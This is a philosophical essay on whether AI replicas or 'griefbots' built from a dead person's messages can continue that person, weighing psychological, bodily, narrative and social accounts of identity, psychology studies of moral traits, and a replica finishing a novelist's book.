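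**Intentions.** Alan once told his brother that he would pay for his niece's driving lessons when she turned seventeen. A chatbot can report the plan but not act on it. An AI agent with access to a calendar and a bank account might send the money, and the payment would depend on Alan's intention. So would a standing order he had set up before he died, and nobody thinks the bank's computer continues Alan. Parfit would agree, because one psychological connection is far too few for continuity. Alan's intention was also tied to much else in his mind. If his niece had developed epilepsy, he would have dropped the plan and perhaps bought her a rail pass. The agent might do the same, but it would draw on what the base model has learned about how uncles usually behave.

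**Beliefs.** Here the replica does best and worst, depending on the subject.

| The replica's statement | Suppose that Alan had instead | Would the statement change? |
|---|---|---|
| "I never liked Leeds." | loved Leeds and told his brother so | Yes, because the message would be different |
| "I'm against the death penalty." | held his usual liberal views but privately supported execution | No, because the model infers the answer from his other views |
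| "I loved the scarf Mum knitted." | hated it and thanked her anyway | No, because he would have written the same message |
| "There are 54 countries in Africa." | thought there were about 30 | No, unless he had mentioned it |

All four statements may be true of Alan, in which case the replica would get a perfect score on a test of fidelity. Only the first clearly depends on the belief it reports. The second depends on Alan's general politics, so it carries some information about him, but none about what he thought on this point. The scarf example shows that more records don't always help, since Alan would have used the same words out of politeness either way. In the interviews that Park and colleagues studied, participants had stated answers to only about a tenth of the survey questions, so most of a replica's opinions probably resemble the second or fourth row.

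**Character.** Fine-tuning transmits writing habits. If Alan had sent long, careful paragraphs instead of four-word replies, his replica would write long paragraphs too. But fine-tuning may not transmit his temper. The replica that Wellyanto and colleagues built responded meekly to an insult, perhaps because they had told it to stay on topic. Whoever writes the instructions or replaces the base model can suddenly change a replica's character. Parfit notes that on the Narrow version, a radical and unwanted change made by tampering with someone's brain would break the continuity of their character.

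The number of links that pass the test is not enough to establish strong connectedness. An archive of 169,000 sent messages, like the lead author's, could well contain more than 2,000 opinions, plans and habits. But if we count Alan's messages that finely, we have to count his living mind just as finely, including every face he could recognise and every street he could find his way along. The daily total then rises far above 4,000, and the threshold rises with it.

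Much of what the replica has in common with Alan also came from other people. It can write English and explain how a kettle works, as he could, but the base model could do both before anyone loaded his messages. These similarities don't count as psychological links even under the Widest version, which allows any kind of cause. Parfit still defines a quasi-memory as one that depends causally on the past experience, and a belief has to continue, but the model's knowledge of kettles doesn't continue Alan's.

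Shoemaker considers a mixture of this sort, in which blood stores memories and a transfusion gives a patient a few quasi-memories of the donor's actions. The patient would still be the same person, because the donor's memories would be few compared with the patient's own. Shoemaker thinks that a person's own memories must outnumber those from any other single source. In a replica, Alan's records look like the donor's small contribution, and the base model looks like the patient.

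Alan may have contributed more to this replica than any one of the millions of writers whose work went into the base model. But even the largest of several million small contributions is far from supplying half the psychological links that hold over an ordinary day.

### A replica made while the original is alive

In the 1950s the English philosopher Bernard Williams raised a problem that applies even to a perfect copy. He imagined that a man called Charles wakes up claiming to be Guy Fawkes, with apparent memories that fit everything historians know about Fawkes. If this could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert. They can't both be Fawkes, because then Charles and Robert would be the same person, and neither has a better claim than the other. Any number of people can make claims that fit one life, but Williams held, as Shoemaker quotes him, that "identity is a one-one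 relation".

Software is routinely duplicated. In ten years, Alan's widow and daughter could open separate conversations with his replica at the same moment. Both conversations would start from the same files and then diverge. If the replica in one conversation were Alan, the replica in the other would be too, even though only the widow's had just heard that the house was sold.

A replica can also exist at the same time as the original person. In some rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, the lead author and his replica both typed to the same judge, and he wrote only his own messages. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes DigiDan, a version of GPT-3 that Strasser and others fine-tuned on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts found it difficult to tell its answers from Dennett's, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance.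 Dennett regarded such replicas as counterfeits and had agreed to DigiDan on condition that it would not outlast him. The researchers deleted it after he died in 2024.

Shoemaker and Parfit both deal with duplication by adding a condition. In Shoemaker's version, quasi-memory preserves identity only if its causal chain has not branched. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes identity depend on things that seem irrelevant. Suppose a company finishes Alan's replica on Monday and he dies on Tuesday. The replica can't be Alan, even on Wednesday, because the chain branched while he was alive. If the company had finished the same replica from the same files on Wednesday instead, the condition would not have excluded it.

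Parfit's imaginary journey continues with such a case, which he calls the Branch-Line Case. Several years later he presses the green button again, but a new scanner now records travellers without destroying them. It has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. Over an intercom, his copy on Mars tries to console him. The copy loves Parfit's wife, will help bring up his children and will finish the book he is writing. Parfit accepts that the copy is someone else, because it feels nothing when he pinches himself. But he argues that his situation is about as good as ordinary survival, rather than almost as bad as ordinary death.

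### If identity is not what matters

Shoemaker describes an operation in which surgeons divide a brain and put the halves into two bodies. Both patients wake up and make memory claims that fit the donor's life. If only one half had survived, most people who accept a psychological theory of identity would say that the donor had survived. With two survivors, the donor can't be identical to both, and there is no reason to choose one. But each is related to the donor exactly as a sole survivor would have been, and it is hard to see how the donor could lose everything because a second transplant also succeeded.

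By 1976, Parfit had concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival. He reasoned that the donor's relation to each survivor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though that relation isn't identity. In *Reasons and Persons*, he says that what matters is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, whatever its cause.

Many people will disagree with Parfit. Someone who believes that a person is a soul, or that identity is some further fact beyond bodies and mental states, will say that one of the two patients might be the donor, even if nobody can find out which. Butler thought it absurd to abandon strict identity, because if the man who wakes tomorrow is only someone *like* me, I have no more reason to care what happens to him than what happens to anyone else. Parfit replies that we have no evidence of such a further fact, and that Relation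 R gives us enough reason to care. Shoemaker also found it implausible that someone about to divide should feel as if they were about to die, since division would be something "lived through".

If Parfit is right, it no longer counts against Alan's replica that it overlapped with him, that it can run in two conversations at once or that its links to him pass through a company's servers. Its supporters may not even have to say whether it is Alan. Parfit gives the example of a club that stops meeting, and whose members start a club with the same name and rules some years later. Unless the old rules covered this, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even if we know everything that happened. He thinks some questions about survival are "empty" in the same way.

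But Relation R still has to hold to a high enough degree. Parfit's copy on Mars had all of his psychology, down to the half-formed plan for the next chapter. The empty questions arise when psychological connectedness is reduced but still considerable, and the four kinds of link suggest that Alan's replica has much less than that. If Relation R is what matters, rather than identity, a replica with a small part of it gives Alan a small part of what matters.

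In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who backs herself up every year. She is destroyed in a parachuting accident, and a new Shriya starts up from a backup made five months earlier. She has lost five months and will have to retake her knitting course. The loss would be more serious with a ten-year-old backup, and much more like death with one from when she was five. Schwitzgebel concludes that sameness may be a matter of degree. However, Shriya's backup contains all the states that produced her behaviour up to the date it was made, whereas Alan's archive contains only some of his behaviour, with gaps in every year of his life, including the last.

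### Rebuilding a mind from its records

David Chalmers's 2010 essay *The Singularity* takes seriously the possibility that a future builder could work back from a person's behaviour to their mind. A superintelligent system might have brain scans, genetic material, audio and video, everything the person wrote and what others said about them. Because human minds are built in broadly similar ways, these records might be enough to reconstruct something that functions almost exactly as the original did. Chalmers describes a pessimistic view, on which the result is only a copy, and an optimistic view, on which it is as if the person had woken from a long coma.

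This is a much better candidate for continuation than a chatbot with a man's text messages, and anyone who accepts that Parfit survives on Mars has little reason to reject it merely because it arrives late. Its weakness is in the records. Write *f*(*m*) for the records that a mind *m* leaves, and *g* for the method of reconstruction. If two possible minds would leave the same records, the method must give the same result for both:

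if *f*(*m*₁) = *f*(*m*₂), then *g*(*f*(*m*₁)) = *g*(*f*(*m*₂))

Suppose one possible Alan hated the scarf his mother gave him and another loved it, but both thanked her in the same words and left identical records. However intelligent the system is, it will rebuild the same man from either set. A record of when he wore the scarf could help it guess correctly, because people who wear a scarf only when their mother visits usually dislike it. Better records would distinguish more of the possible Alans, and a sufficiently detailed brain scan might distinguish nearly all of them. But families don't have such scans, and a great many different people would fit the same letters and few hours of video.

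Karpus and Strasser make a more modest claim, which could apply to replicas that already exist. They start from Parfit's view that psychological links matter and bodies don't, and that these links come in degrees. They infer that personhood can also extend in degrees. A replica with all the original's psychology, possibly including consciousness, would extend the person almost completely. They don't expect one soon, so they turn to what they call a "zombie" replica. It has no experiences, but the original's beliefs and desires help determine its behaviour.

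Their answer depends on whether psychological connectedness requires consciousness, which they leave open. If it doesn't, a zombie replica can carry at least a "sliver" of the original's personhood. If it does, the replica carries none, but it can still pass slivers on to living people, who may sincerely adopt the original's beliefs after talking to it. They add that those beliefs may have to come from the original. Someone who independently reaches the same opinion, or rejects it after hearing it, does not extend the person.

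That last condition rules out much the same things as the counterfactual test, so less of what a replica says can count as a sliver. Alan's dislike of Leeds may qualify. The replica's opposition to the death penalty doesn't, even if Alan happened to share it, and neither does anything the listener learns from an invented story about a cottage. A listener who can't tell the difference may adopt the base model's opinions and believe they were Alan's.

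Karpus and Strasser note that their argument also applies to books. If readers adopt an author's views, slivers of the author continue in them, and parts of Jesus and Muhammad would continue in their followers. They ask whether this is "bonkers" and concede that a critic could treat it as a refutation of their premises. One could avoid this result by requiring consciousness or the ability to form one's own beliefs. They are also willing to accept it, because they think a sliver is far too little for a person to continue. A chatbot usually contains more information about someone than a book does, but it also generates the words, so more depends on how well it interprets the person.

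Parfit had come close to this view when he wrote about his own death. Karpus and Strasser quote his remark that death would break the more direct relations between his present and future experiences, "but it will not break various other relations". People would remember him, think thoughts that his had influenced and act on his advice, none of which requires software. He found this consoling, and it made him less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people's.

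*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2024) takes a similar position from a medical perspective, arguing that replicas may secure some of the benefits people want from a longer life even if they don't literally extend the person on the dominant philosophical accounts. Humphreys argued that griefbots really do continue us if psychological continuity is what matters, though he did not assume that it is. Even on that view, a replica like Alan's does not continue him, because it has too few of the links that Parfit's definition of continuity requires. It has some, as Alan's brother does if he has avoided Leeds since 2016 because of what Alan told him.

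## Do bodily, narrative and social accounts of identity give a different answer?

Alan's replica failed the psychological test because it preserved too few of his memories, beliefs and intentions. Many philosophers think counting these psychological links is the wrong way to decide who someone is. Some hold that Alan was an animal or a brain, so no number of messages could continue him. Others think a person's life story, or how other people treat him, helps make him who he is. These last accounts seem more promising for a replica, because a family can keep telling Alan's story and talking to "Alan".

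### The same animal or the same brain

Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, defends the view that each of us is one and the same thing as a human organism. This may sound too obvious to need defending, but he thinks that probably nine out of ten philosophers who write about personal identity reject it or make claims that rule it out. His main argument concerns whoever is sitting in your chair:

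1. A human animal is sitting there.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thing sitting there that is thinking.

It follows that you are the animal. Avoiding this conclusion means rejecting one of the three premises, and each is awkward to reject. If you are a person distinct from the animal but made of the same matter, the animal has a working brain too, so it is hard to see why it can't think. If it can, there are two thinkers in the chair, and you have no obvious way of knowing which one you are.

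On one common version of animalism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a human animal continues to exist for exactly as long as its biological life continues. Alan's circulation and metabolism have stopped, and the replica never had any, so on this view Alan no longer exists and the replica is not him. Some animalists believe that a dead animal continues to exist as a corpse, in which case Alan is the body in the cemetery.

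Better data would not help, because copying information does not move the original. If Alan's daughter scans one of his letters and emails the file to her uncle, the letter is still in her drawer. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) similarly questions whether merely transferring information could move a human being into a computer. It could if Alan had always been something like a program. But a program, such as a web browser, can have many instances, so there could then literally be more than one of him.

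Olson's animalism is a claim about human beings, and he allows that there might be inorganic people. A much more advanced replica of Alan could therefore be a person, but it would be a new person rather than Alan.

The usual objection to animalism relies on a transplant like Brownson's. If surgeons move Alan's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into another man's empty head, the patient who wakes will believe he is Alan, and most people will agree. But the surgeons only moved an organ, and the animal they took it from may still be breathing. If Alan went with his cerebrum, he was never that animal. Animalists often reply that people are judging by what they care about in Alan, which could go with the cerebrum even if Alan himself did not.

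The transplant case doesn't show that a replica could preserve a person, because Alan survived through a piece of his brain, which a replica doesn't have. Jeff McMahan and, late in his life, Derek Parfit concluded that we are made up of only the parts that directly produce thought, and so are roughly the size of our brains. *Who Doesn't Have a Problem of Too Many Thinkers?* gives their answer to Olson, which is that the animal thinks only in the sense that one of its parts does, much as a car hoots because its horn does.

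In 1970 Bernard Williams, who had raised the Guy Fawkes problem, published a thought experiment that favours the body. Someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that a surgeon will first replace your memories with another person's. Few people find this reassuring, because it sounds as if they will be confused as well as in pain. If you would still be the one in pain because you keep your body or brain, then what happens to a replica with Alan's memories doesn't happen to Alan. But Williams showed that people have the opposite reaction when the same events are described as two people exchanging bodies, so the case can't settle the matter by itself.

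Another challenge to the brain view is a thought experiment in which Alan's neurons are replaced one at a time, while he is awake, with chips that do the same work. If he would survive this, living tissue isn't essential. That would support counting an artificial brain as Alan if it had gradually taken over from his own. On this view, even a well-preserved brain would be a stronger candidate for being Alan than a language model that took over nothing from his brain.

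### Experience, and whose experience it is

The philosopher Barry Dainton starts from the continuity of experience, such as hearing each note of a tune run into the next. He holds that a person lasts as long as their capacity for one unified stream of experience. He speaks of a capacity because the stream itself seems to stop in dreamless sleep, which people survive. A critic can ask what makes the capacity in the morning the same one rather than a new one just like it. The natural answer is that the same brain has it, which brings back the brain view.

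Alan's stream of experience ended when he died and did not continue on a company's server. If the replica has no experience at all, it fails this test. It would also fail most of the others, because Locke's person is a conscious thinker and McMahan's is a brain that can produce consciousness. Animalism is an exception because it doesn't require consciousness. Olson accepts that a human animal in a permanent vegetative state still exists, though its mental capacities are gone. But the replica isn't the animal that Alan was, so it fails on this account too.

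People disagree about whether current language models have any experience, partly because scientists disagree about what produces it in humans. On global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as speech, planning and memory. Software with the right design might do this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system, so an ordinary digital chip would have almost none, whatever program it ran. Other researchers think consciousness depends on being a living body that has to keep itself alive.

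In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long checked AI systems against a list of features drawn from several theories of consciousness. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. David Chalmers put the chance that the language models of that year were conscious below 10 percent, and thought it considerably higher for their successors within a decade. Models have become far more capable since then, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because on some of these theories ability isn't the right measure of consciousness.

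What a griefbot says about its feelings is especially weak evidence that it has any. The base model learned from many human descriptions of feelings, and the builder then told it to speak as a man who had them. If Alan often wrote that he was lonely in Leeds, the griefbot is likely to say "I get lonely here" whether or not it feels lonely. Brunet avoids the problem by setting consciousness aside and studying only what an observer can detect.

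If researchers proved that Alan's replica was conscious, people would have reason to worry about how they treated it, but they still wouldn't know whether it was Alan, since other people are conscious without being him. The replica might sincerely believe that it was Alan and be wrong, just as Charles would be wrong about being Guy Fawkes.

It would also be unclear what was conscious. If each conversation had its own stream of experience, Alan's widow and daughter would each be talking to a different subject. If the base model had the experience, a single subject would be speaking to both of them as Alan and to thousands of other families as other people.

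### The story of a life

Marya Schechtman, who doubted that memories could move between minds intact, argued in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that "who is this?" covers two questions. One is whether the man at the door is the same individual who left last year. The other is which actions, experiences and traits make him who he is. A widow who says "that wasn't him" about something cruel her husband did is addressing the second question. She means that the act was out of character, not that someone else did it.

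Schechtman answered the second question by arguing that people become persons when they understand their lives as a continuing story. They should be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it has to fit the basic facts, but they needn't write it down or think about it often. This account helps explain why someone feels shame about what he did at twenty or saves for a pension at forty, which would be odd if his life were only a series of similar moments. Galen Strawson objected that many people, himself included, don't experience their lives as a story yet live well. Schechtman's defenders can reply that the story may be mostly implicit.

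A replica can tell Alan's story, perhaps more coherently than he could. But Alan also used the story to make decisions, which then became part of it. Having decided that Leeds was a mistake, he might have turned down a job there or warned his niece against the city. He stopped adding to the story when he died. A replica that remembers its conversations could develop its own story, but that story would begin on the day the company switched it on. The decades before that would be part of the replica's past only if it were already Alan, so the story can't be what makes it him.

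The narrative account also seemed to leave out babies and people with severe dementia, who can't tell a story about themselves. In *Staying Alive* (2014), Schechtman moved to what she calls the person life view, on which a person is an individual who lives a certain kind of life. That life combines a body that grows and ages, a developing mind, and dealings with other people in a society that has a place for persons. These usually occur together, but none is strictly necessary. A baby can't explain who she is, but her parents name her, talk to her and expect things of her. A woman with dementia who no longer recognises her son is still living the same life in which she brought him up.

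Schechtman's account fits the way people treat one another from birth to old age much better than a theory designed for articulate adults does. Critics worry that it makes someone's existence depend on custom, so that a cruel society could make people cease to exist by ignoring them. Schechtman can answer that ignored people still have bodies and minds of the right kind.

The person life view is harder to use against a replica than animalism is, because it has no single test that the replica fails. If an artificial being had all of Alan's psychology, lived in his house and took his place in the family, someone who accepts the view would have to think hard about whether it was Alan. A chatbot has only part of his psychology and none of the rest. The daughter can wish it a happy birthday, but it doesn't get older. The social practices that gave Alan a place as a person also include funerals,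 death certificates and wills, through which everyone around him has treated his life as over.

### When other people hold an identity in place

Hilde Lindemann, an American philosopher, gives other people a larger part in a person's identity. In *Holding and Letting Go* (2014), she describes a personal identity as made of interwoven stories, some the person's own and some told by others. Families *hold* a member in their identity when they act on those stories. For example, if a woman with dementia always wore pearls to dinner but can no longer remember to put them on, her daughter may do it for her. Lindemann drew on the short life of her sister Carla, who was born with severe brain damage and whose family still treated her as one of them.

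Holding can go wrong when a family keeps to a story that no longer fits, as when parents go on treating a grown man as the careless boy he used to be. If other people's stories could make an identity without limit, it is also unclear what would happen when those stories conflicted. His widow and brother, for example, might maintain quite different identities for Alan. Lindemann answers that some stories are better than others because they explain more and fit better with what the person does.

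Love and good stories aren't enough for personhood on her account either. It also requires a human being with enough mental activity to have a personality, who expresses it through the body, and other people who recognise and respond to that expression. Alan's family can still respond, but no human being is now expressing his personality through a body. The replica also adds to the tissue of stories about him. When it mentions a cottage in Whitby that he never saw, a company's model has added a detail that came from neither him nor anyone who knew him.

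Bamford and Danaher apply the social idea to machines, arguing that moving a personality into an artificial body would also require maintaining a network of interactions with the people around it and a shared belief that the person had continued. Their example is the Dalai Lama. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) cites a case in which searchers chose the fourteenth partly because he could pick out the object that had belonged to his predecessor. Unlike Tibetan Buddhists, Alan's family have no long tradition of recognising a successor. If his daughter calls the replica "Dad" while his son refuses to speak to it, they don't share the belief that he has continued.

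A community can be wrong about who someone is. In 1556 a man arrived in the French village of Artigat and said he was Martin Guerre, a peasant who had left eight years earlier. He knew a great deal about Guerre's past, and Guerre's wife and most of the village accepted him. He and the wife lived together for about three years before a quarrel with the family led to a trial, during which the real Guerre came back. The impostor, Arnaud du Tilh, had Guerre's life story, a passable imitation of his manner and his social position, but he was still du Tilh, and the court had him hanged. A defender of the social account can reply that the story failed to fit the facts, but that reply concedes that the facts about which man was which don't depend on the story.

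In *Digital Souls* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Stokes separates the *self* from the *person*, which lets him accept both "he is gone" and "he is still with us". The self is the subject of present experience, and it either exists tomorrow or does not. The person extends over a whole lifetime and is the one other people know, love and sometimes wrong. Alan's self ended with his death, but Alan the person can persist for others in their memories, in photographs and on his old profile page. This makes sense of the feeling that spreading a lie about a dead man wrongs *him*, even though he will never hear it. A sceptic will say that "he persists for us" just means that people remember him.

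If Stokes is right, Justin Harrison can be wrong about his mother's self and still have a point in saying she is "not all the way gone". But Stokes is wary of replicas. A photograph helps the family remember Alan as someone who has died, whereas a replica produces sentences that were never his. It can come to stand in for him, so that what persists for the family is less and less Alan.

### What people treat as essential

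If recognition matters, so do the criteria people use to decide whether someone is still the same person. Strohminger and Nichols studied these criteria in five experiments. In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car accident, and rated whether the patient was still Jim on a scale from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before and 3.7 when he had lost all his memories. It was highest when he had lost his conscience, but at 4.8 it was still only slightly on the "not Jim" side.

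Two other experiments covered many more traits. In one, participants imagined a pill that permanently removed a single trait. In the other, they imagined seeing a friend for the first time in 40 years and learning how he had changed. They rated how much each change altered the person, from 0 to 100 percent.

| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill | Changed in an old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60.7% | 62.3% |
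| Personality | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Memory | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Perception | 37.7% | 29.7% |

Scores for individual memories differed widely from the averages. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4 percent, while losing memories of commuting to work scored 21.7 percent. An archive full of travel arrangements would mostly preserve memories like those of commuting.

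When 118 people had to choose which of two traits would survive a reincarnation that preserved the "true self", they chose "honest" 89 percent of the time when it was an option, but "funny" only 23 percent of the time when that was an option. "Creative" ranked highest of the ten non-moral traits, at 47 percent, but below "wholesome", the lowest-ranked moral trait.

These participants were paid volunteers imagining strange events, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied 248 relatives, mostly spouses, of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy, honesty and self-control. Alzheimer's disease is better known for destroying memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly takes away control of the muscles.

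| | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives who took part | 58 | 114 | 76 |
| "Still the same person underneath" (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| "Ever seem like a stranger" (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Difficulty with daily life (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three groups had about equal difficulty with daily life, so the severity of the illness can't explain the pattern. In a statistical model that included all the symptoms, relatives reported 0.73 standard deviations more change in identity for each additional standard deviation of change in moral traits. The figure was 0.15 for loss of language and close to zero for memory loss and for change in non-moral traits such as humour, creativity and sociability. Moral change was also associated with a worse relationship with the patient, and relatives' feeling that the patient was no longer the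 same person accounted for nearly all of that association.

Memory may matter more than this suggests. Among the 114 Alzheimer's families, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. The participants came from online support groups, and each rated both the patient's character and identity on a single occasion, so someone in an unhappy marriage might have rated both harshly.

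The small effect of language is relevant to griefbots because fluent language is what they have most of. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, Strohminger suggests that when people lose the ability to convey their thoughts, others may easily see them as having vanished. A replica that answers in full sentences might make the person seem still present, even if its opinions differ from theirs.

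The basic pattern from 2014 seems solid. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies, records a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025. Psychologists disagree about what the pattern means. Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, object that many such experiments confuse being similar with being the same individual. A woman who says her husband is "not the same person" since his dementia doesn't think another man has replaced him, and she still visits him. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) reply that the simplest reading is the literal one: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." *The moral self and moral duties* concludes that similarity can't explain all of the earlier results, though its own experimental design couldn't fully separate similarity from identity.

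Neither reading implies that a replica of Alan would be Alan. If people were judging similarity, the experiments show what would make a replica seem like him, but even a perfect likeness wouldn't make it him, just as passing for Guerre didn't make du Tilh Guerre. If they were judging identity, they were still judging one patient with one body and one past. Alan might cease to exist if he lost his conscience, but it doesn't follow that anything with a conscience like his would be him.

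Making a replica seem like Alan may also be harder than it looks in product demonstrations. Builders can copy catchphrases and life stories fairly well. The experiments didn't cover catchphrases, but participants rated memories, on average, as less essential than moral traits. There is much less evidence that replicas capture character. In the study by Park and colleagues, replicas given an interview and a survey predicted how much money people shared no better than replicas given only demographics. Much of a replica's apparent kindness probably comes from the base model, which its makers trained to be polite to everyone, including people Alan disliked.

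Families may not notice errors that make a replica gentler. *One—But Not the Same* mentions a 2015 finding by Tobia that people are more willing to call someone the same person after a moral improvement than after a decline. A replica gentler than Alan might therefore pass more easily than a harsher one, though nobody has tested this. But meekness helped give one replica away in the Personal Imitation Game, so a gentler replica won't always pass.

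Brunet points out that the studies of moral traits measured people's judgments about illness and imaginary change, and that no published experiment has had people talk to a replica for months to see how they can tell it from the person. He proposes such an experiment, with two competing predictions. Close relatives might first notice that the replica's values or style have drifted, or they might first notice that nothing wears it down, that it bears no grudges and that it never seems changed by anything that has happened to it.

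## If the person does not survive, can a replica still carry on what they cared about?

People often care about what will happen after they die. A parent with a terminal illness may write letters for their child to open on birthdays the parent won't live to see. Alan planned to pay for his niece's driving lessons, and he could want her to have them even if he didn't expect to be alive when she took them. So even if a replica of Alan would not be Alan, it might still do some of the things he wanted more time for.

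Iglesias, Earp and colleagues defend a cautious version of this idea in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, which the *American Journal of Bioethics* published with a set of commentaries in February 2025. They ask why someone might want to live beyond about 120 years, the current natural limit, and whether a replica could serve any of those reasons. They don't claim that a replica extends anyone's life, and they don't favor any theory of identity.

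### Three reasons for wanting more time

They consider three aims:

- Experience: to go on having conscious experiences, especially good ones.
- Legacy: to make a lasting contribution, have others recognise the value of one's life, and shape the future.
- Relationships: to support particular people one loves, and to let one's relationships with them develop.

Iglesias and colleagues think a replica would most likely fail to serve the first aim but could partly serve the other two. Only some goals require the person to be there when they are met. In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) write that a replica can't let a dead parent hear their child's piano recital, but it might finish the long letter of advice that the parent had meant the child to read at eighteen.

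Andrew Kaplan, who signed up early for HereAfter and was then 78, called it "a kind of limited immortality". But he described it as a way for future relatives to learn where they came from, and they can do that whether or not he experiences anything.

The second and third aims each combine two wishes. Someone may want a disease cured, which anyone could do, and also want to be remembered for curing it, which requires having done it themselves. A father may want his daughter to be happy and also want to go on being her father. A replica is more likely to fulfil the first wish in each pair than the second, and the same is true of a trust fund. Iglesias and colleagues suggest that governments already paying for research on longer lives might give replicas more priority. That would make sense only if replicas served these aims better than cheaper means, such as a will, an archive or a friend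 who agrees to help.

### The unfinished novel

Their main example is a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80 percent of her last book. Call her Irene, and suppose the book is planned at 100,000 words. Before she moves into a care home, she fine-tunes a model on everything she has written, including the 80,000 words of the new novel. She also prepares a detailed outline of the rest and leaves a note asking her husband to run the model after her death. He does, and it produces an ending she would have endorsed if she were alive and well.

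Iglesias and colleagues conclude that Irene has, in a sense, finished her novel through the replica, though she would have done better to finish it herself. They accept that the model intended nothing, but Irene's own intentions shaped the result through her outline, which set down her plans for the ending, and through her earlier writing, which carried her skill and imagination into the model.

A replica is unusually well suited to writing fiction. If it invents a cottage in Whitby, it could mislead Alan's daughter, but readers of a novel expect the author to make things up. Iglesias and colleagues similarly suggest that a model's tendency to invent may be a strength when the task is to write something new.

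How much of the ending is Irene's depends on what she left. If her outline has 2,000 words, the model has to expand it tenfold, writing nearly every sentence itself around the events she chose.

| What Irene left | What the replica adds | What Irene can take credit for |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 words, a detailed outline and a request to finish | 20,000 words of prose | Most of the text, the whole plot and the decision to finish |
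| 50,000 words, an outline and a request to finish | 50,000 words of prose | Half the text, the whole plot and the decision to finish |
| 50,000 words and nothing else | The second half, including its plot | The first half |

In the last case, saying that Irene had finished anything would be misleading. Her husband may have good reasons to want an ending, but she never asked for one and had no plan for the model to carry out.

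Other people have finished novels from a dead author's notes. After the fantasy writer Robert Jordan died in 2007, his widow chose Brandon Sanderson to complete *The Wheel of Time*. The covers of the last volumes name both men, so readers know that Sanderson wrote some of the text. A replica makes it easier to overlook the difference between the dead author's writing and the continuation because there is no second author to name on the cover.

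Irene's husband could find out how much the replica's fine-tuning contributed to the ending by giving the same outline and chapters to an ordinary model. If her editor found the two endings equally convincing, the outline and chapters would have contributed a great deal and the fine-tuning little.

### If she would have changed the plan

Suppose the outline ends with the heroine selling her family's farm. In three of her five earlier novels, Irene changed the planned ending while writing the last chapters, because she had come to understand the characters better. If she had stayed well, she would have let the heroine keep the farm.

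The replica's ending may still pass the test Iglesias and colleagues use, which is whether Irene would have endorsed it as a satisfactory way to finish her book. But an author might be satisfied with any of several endings, including some that are worse than the one she would have written.

Whether this matters depends on why she wanted the book finished. If she wanted her readers to learn what happens, or her husband to have the royalties, ending with the sale of the farm is enough. If she wanted the book to be as good as she could make it, the replica has failed her by following the outline, because she did some of her best thinking when she abandoned an outline.

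Irene's husband could tell the replica to depart from her outline wherever she would have. The replica could learn from her earlier books that she often changed her endings, but not what she would have changed in this one. The new ending would probably draw more on other people's novels than on hers. An executor who suspects that someone would have rewritten their will has a similar problem, and normally has to follow the will as it stands. There is a good case for following the outline too, since Irene at least wrote it. Her husband could also print the outline at the back of the book and mark the page where her own text stops.

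### Whose achievement is it?

Marking that page may deprive Irene of some of what she wanted. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025), one of the commentaries, argues that using replicas to get goods of this kind can be self-defeating. Recognition is a clear example. Critics who admire the last chapters and believe that Irene wrote them are praising her for something she didn't do, and they will probably give her less credit if they know a model wrote them.

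Irene can fairly get credit for the plot of the last chapters, but not for how they read, because a novelist's work consists largely of choosing the words and the outline leaves most of that undone. A defender could reply that people credit Antoni Gaudí with the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, although others have built most of it since he died in 1926. But architects always leave the building to others, so Gaudí's credit for the design is like Irene's for the plot.

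*Who Achieves What?* (2025) discusses the subjective side of goods that look objective. A novel is either finished or not, whoever produces the last page. But Irene probably also wanted to finish it herself, to work out the final scene and know that she had got it right. The replica can't give her that, and Iglesias and colleagues don't claim it can. Irene wrote four-fifths of a novel and planned the rest, her husband did what she asked, and a program supplied the missing text. We can describe everything that happened this way without deciding whether she "finished" the book.

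Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers: They Will Matter When Conscious*, also finds it plausible that a replica could serve some aims, and mentions the writer. A conscious replica might care how the novel ended, and someone would be listening when Irene's husband talked to it in the evening. It still wouldn't give Irene more experiences unless it was Irene. Iglesias and colleagues consider whether people could nevertheless have a self-interested concern for what happens to their replicas. Someone who agrees with Parfit that identity isn't what matters could have some such concern.

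If replicas became conscious, making one would also need more justification. Matti Häyry and Amanda Sukenick reject the practice outright in *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created* (2025). Both are antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring children into existence. People who don't share that view could still worry about a conscious replica of Irene, because she would have created a mind to finish a book, without its agreement and perhaps with no way for it to refuse. This worry has little force if the replica feels nothing.

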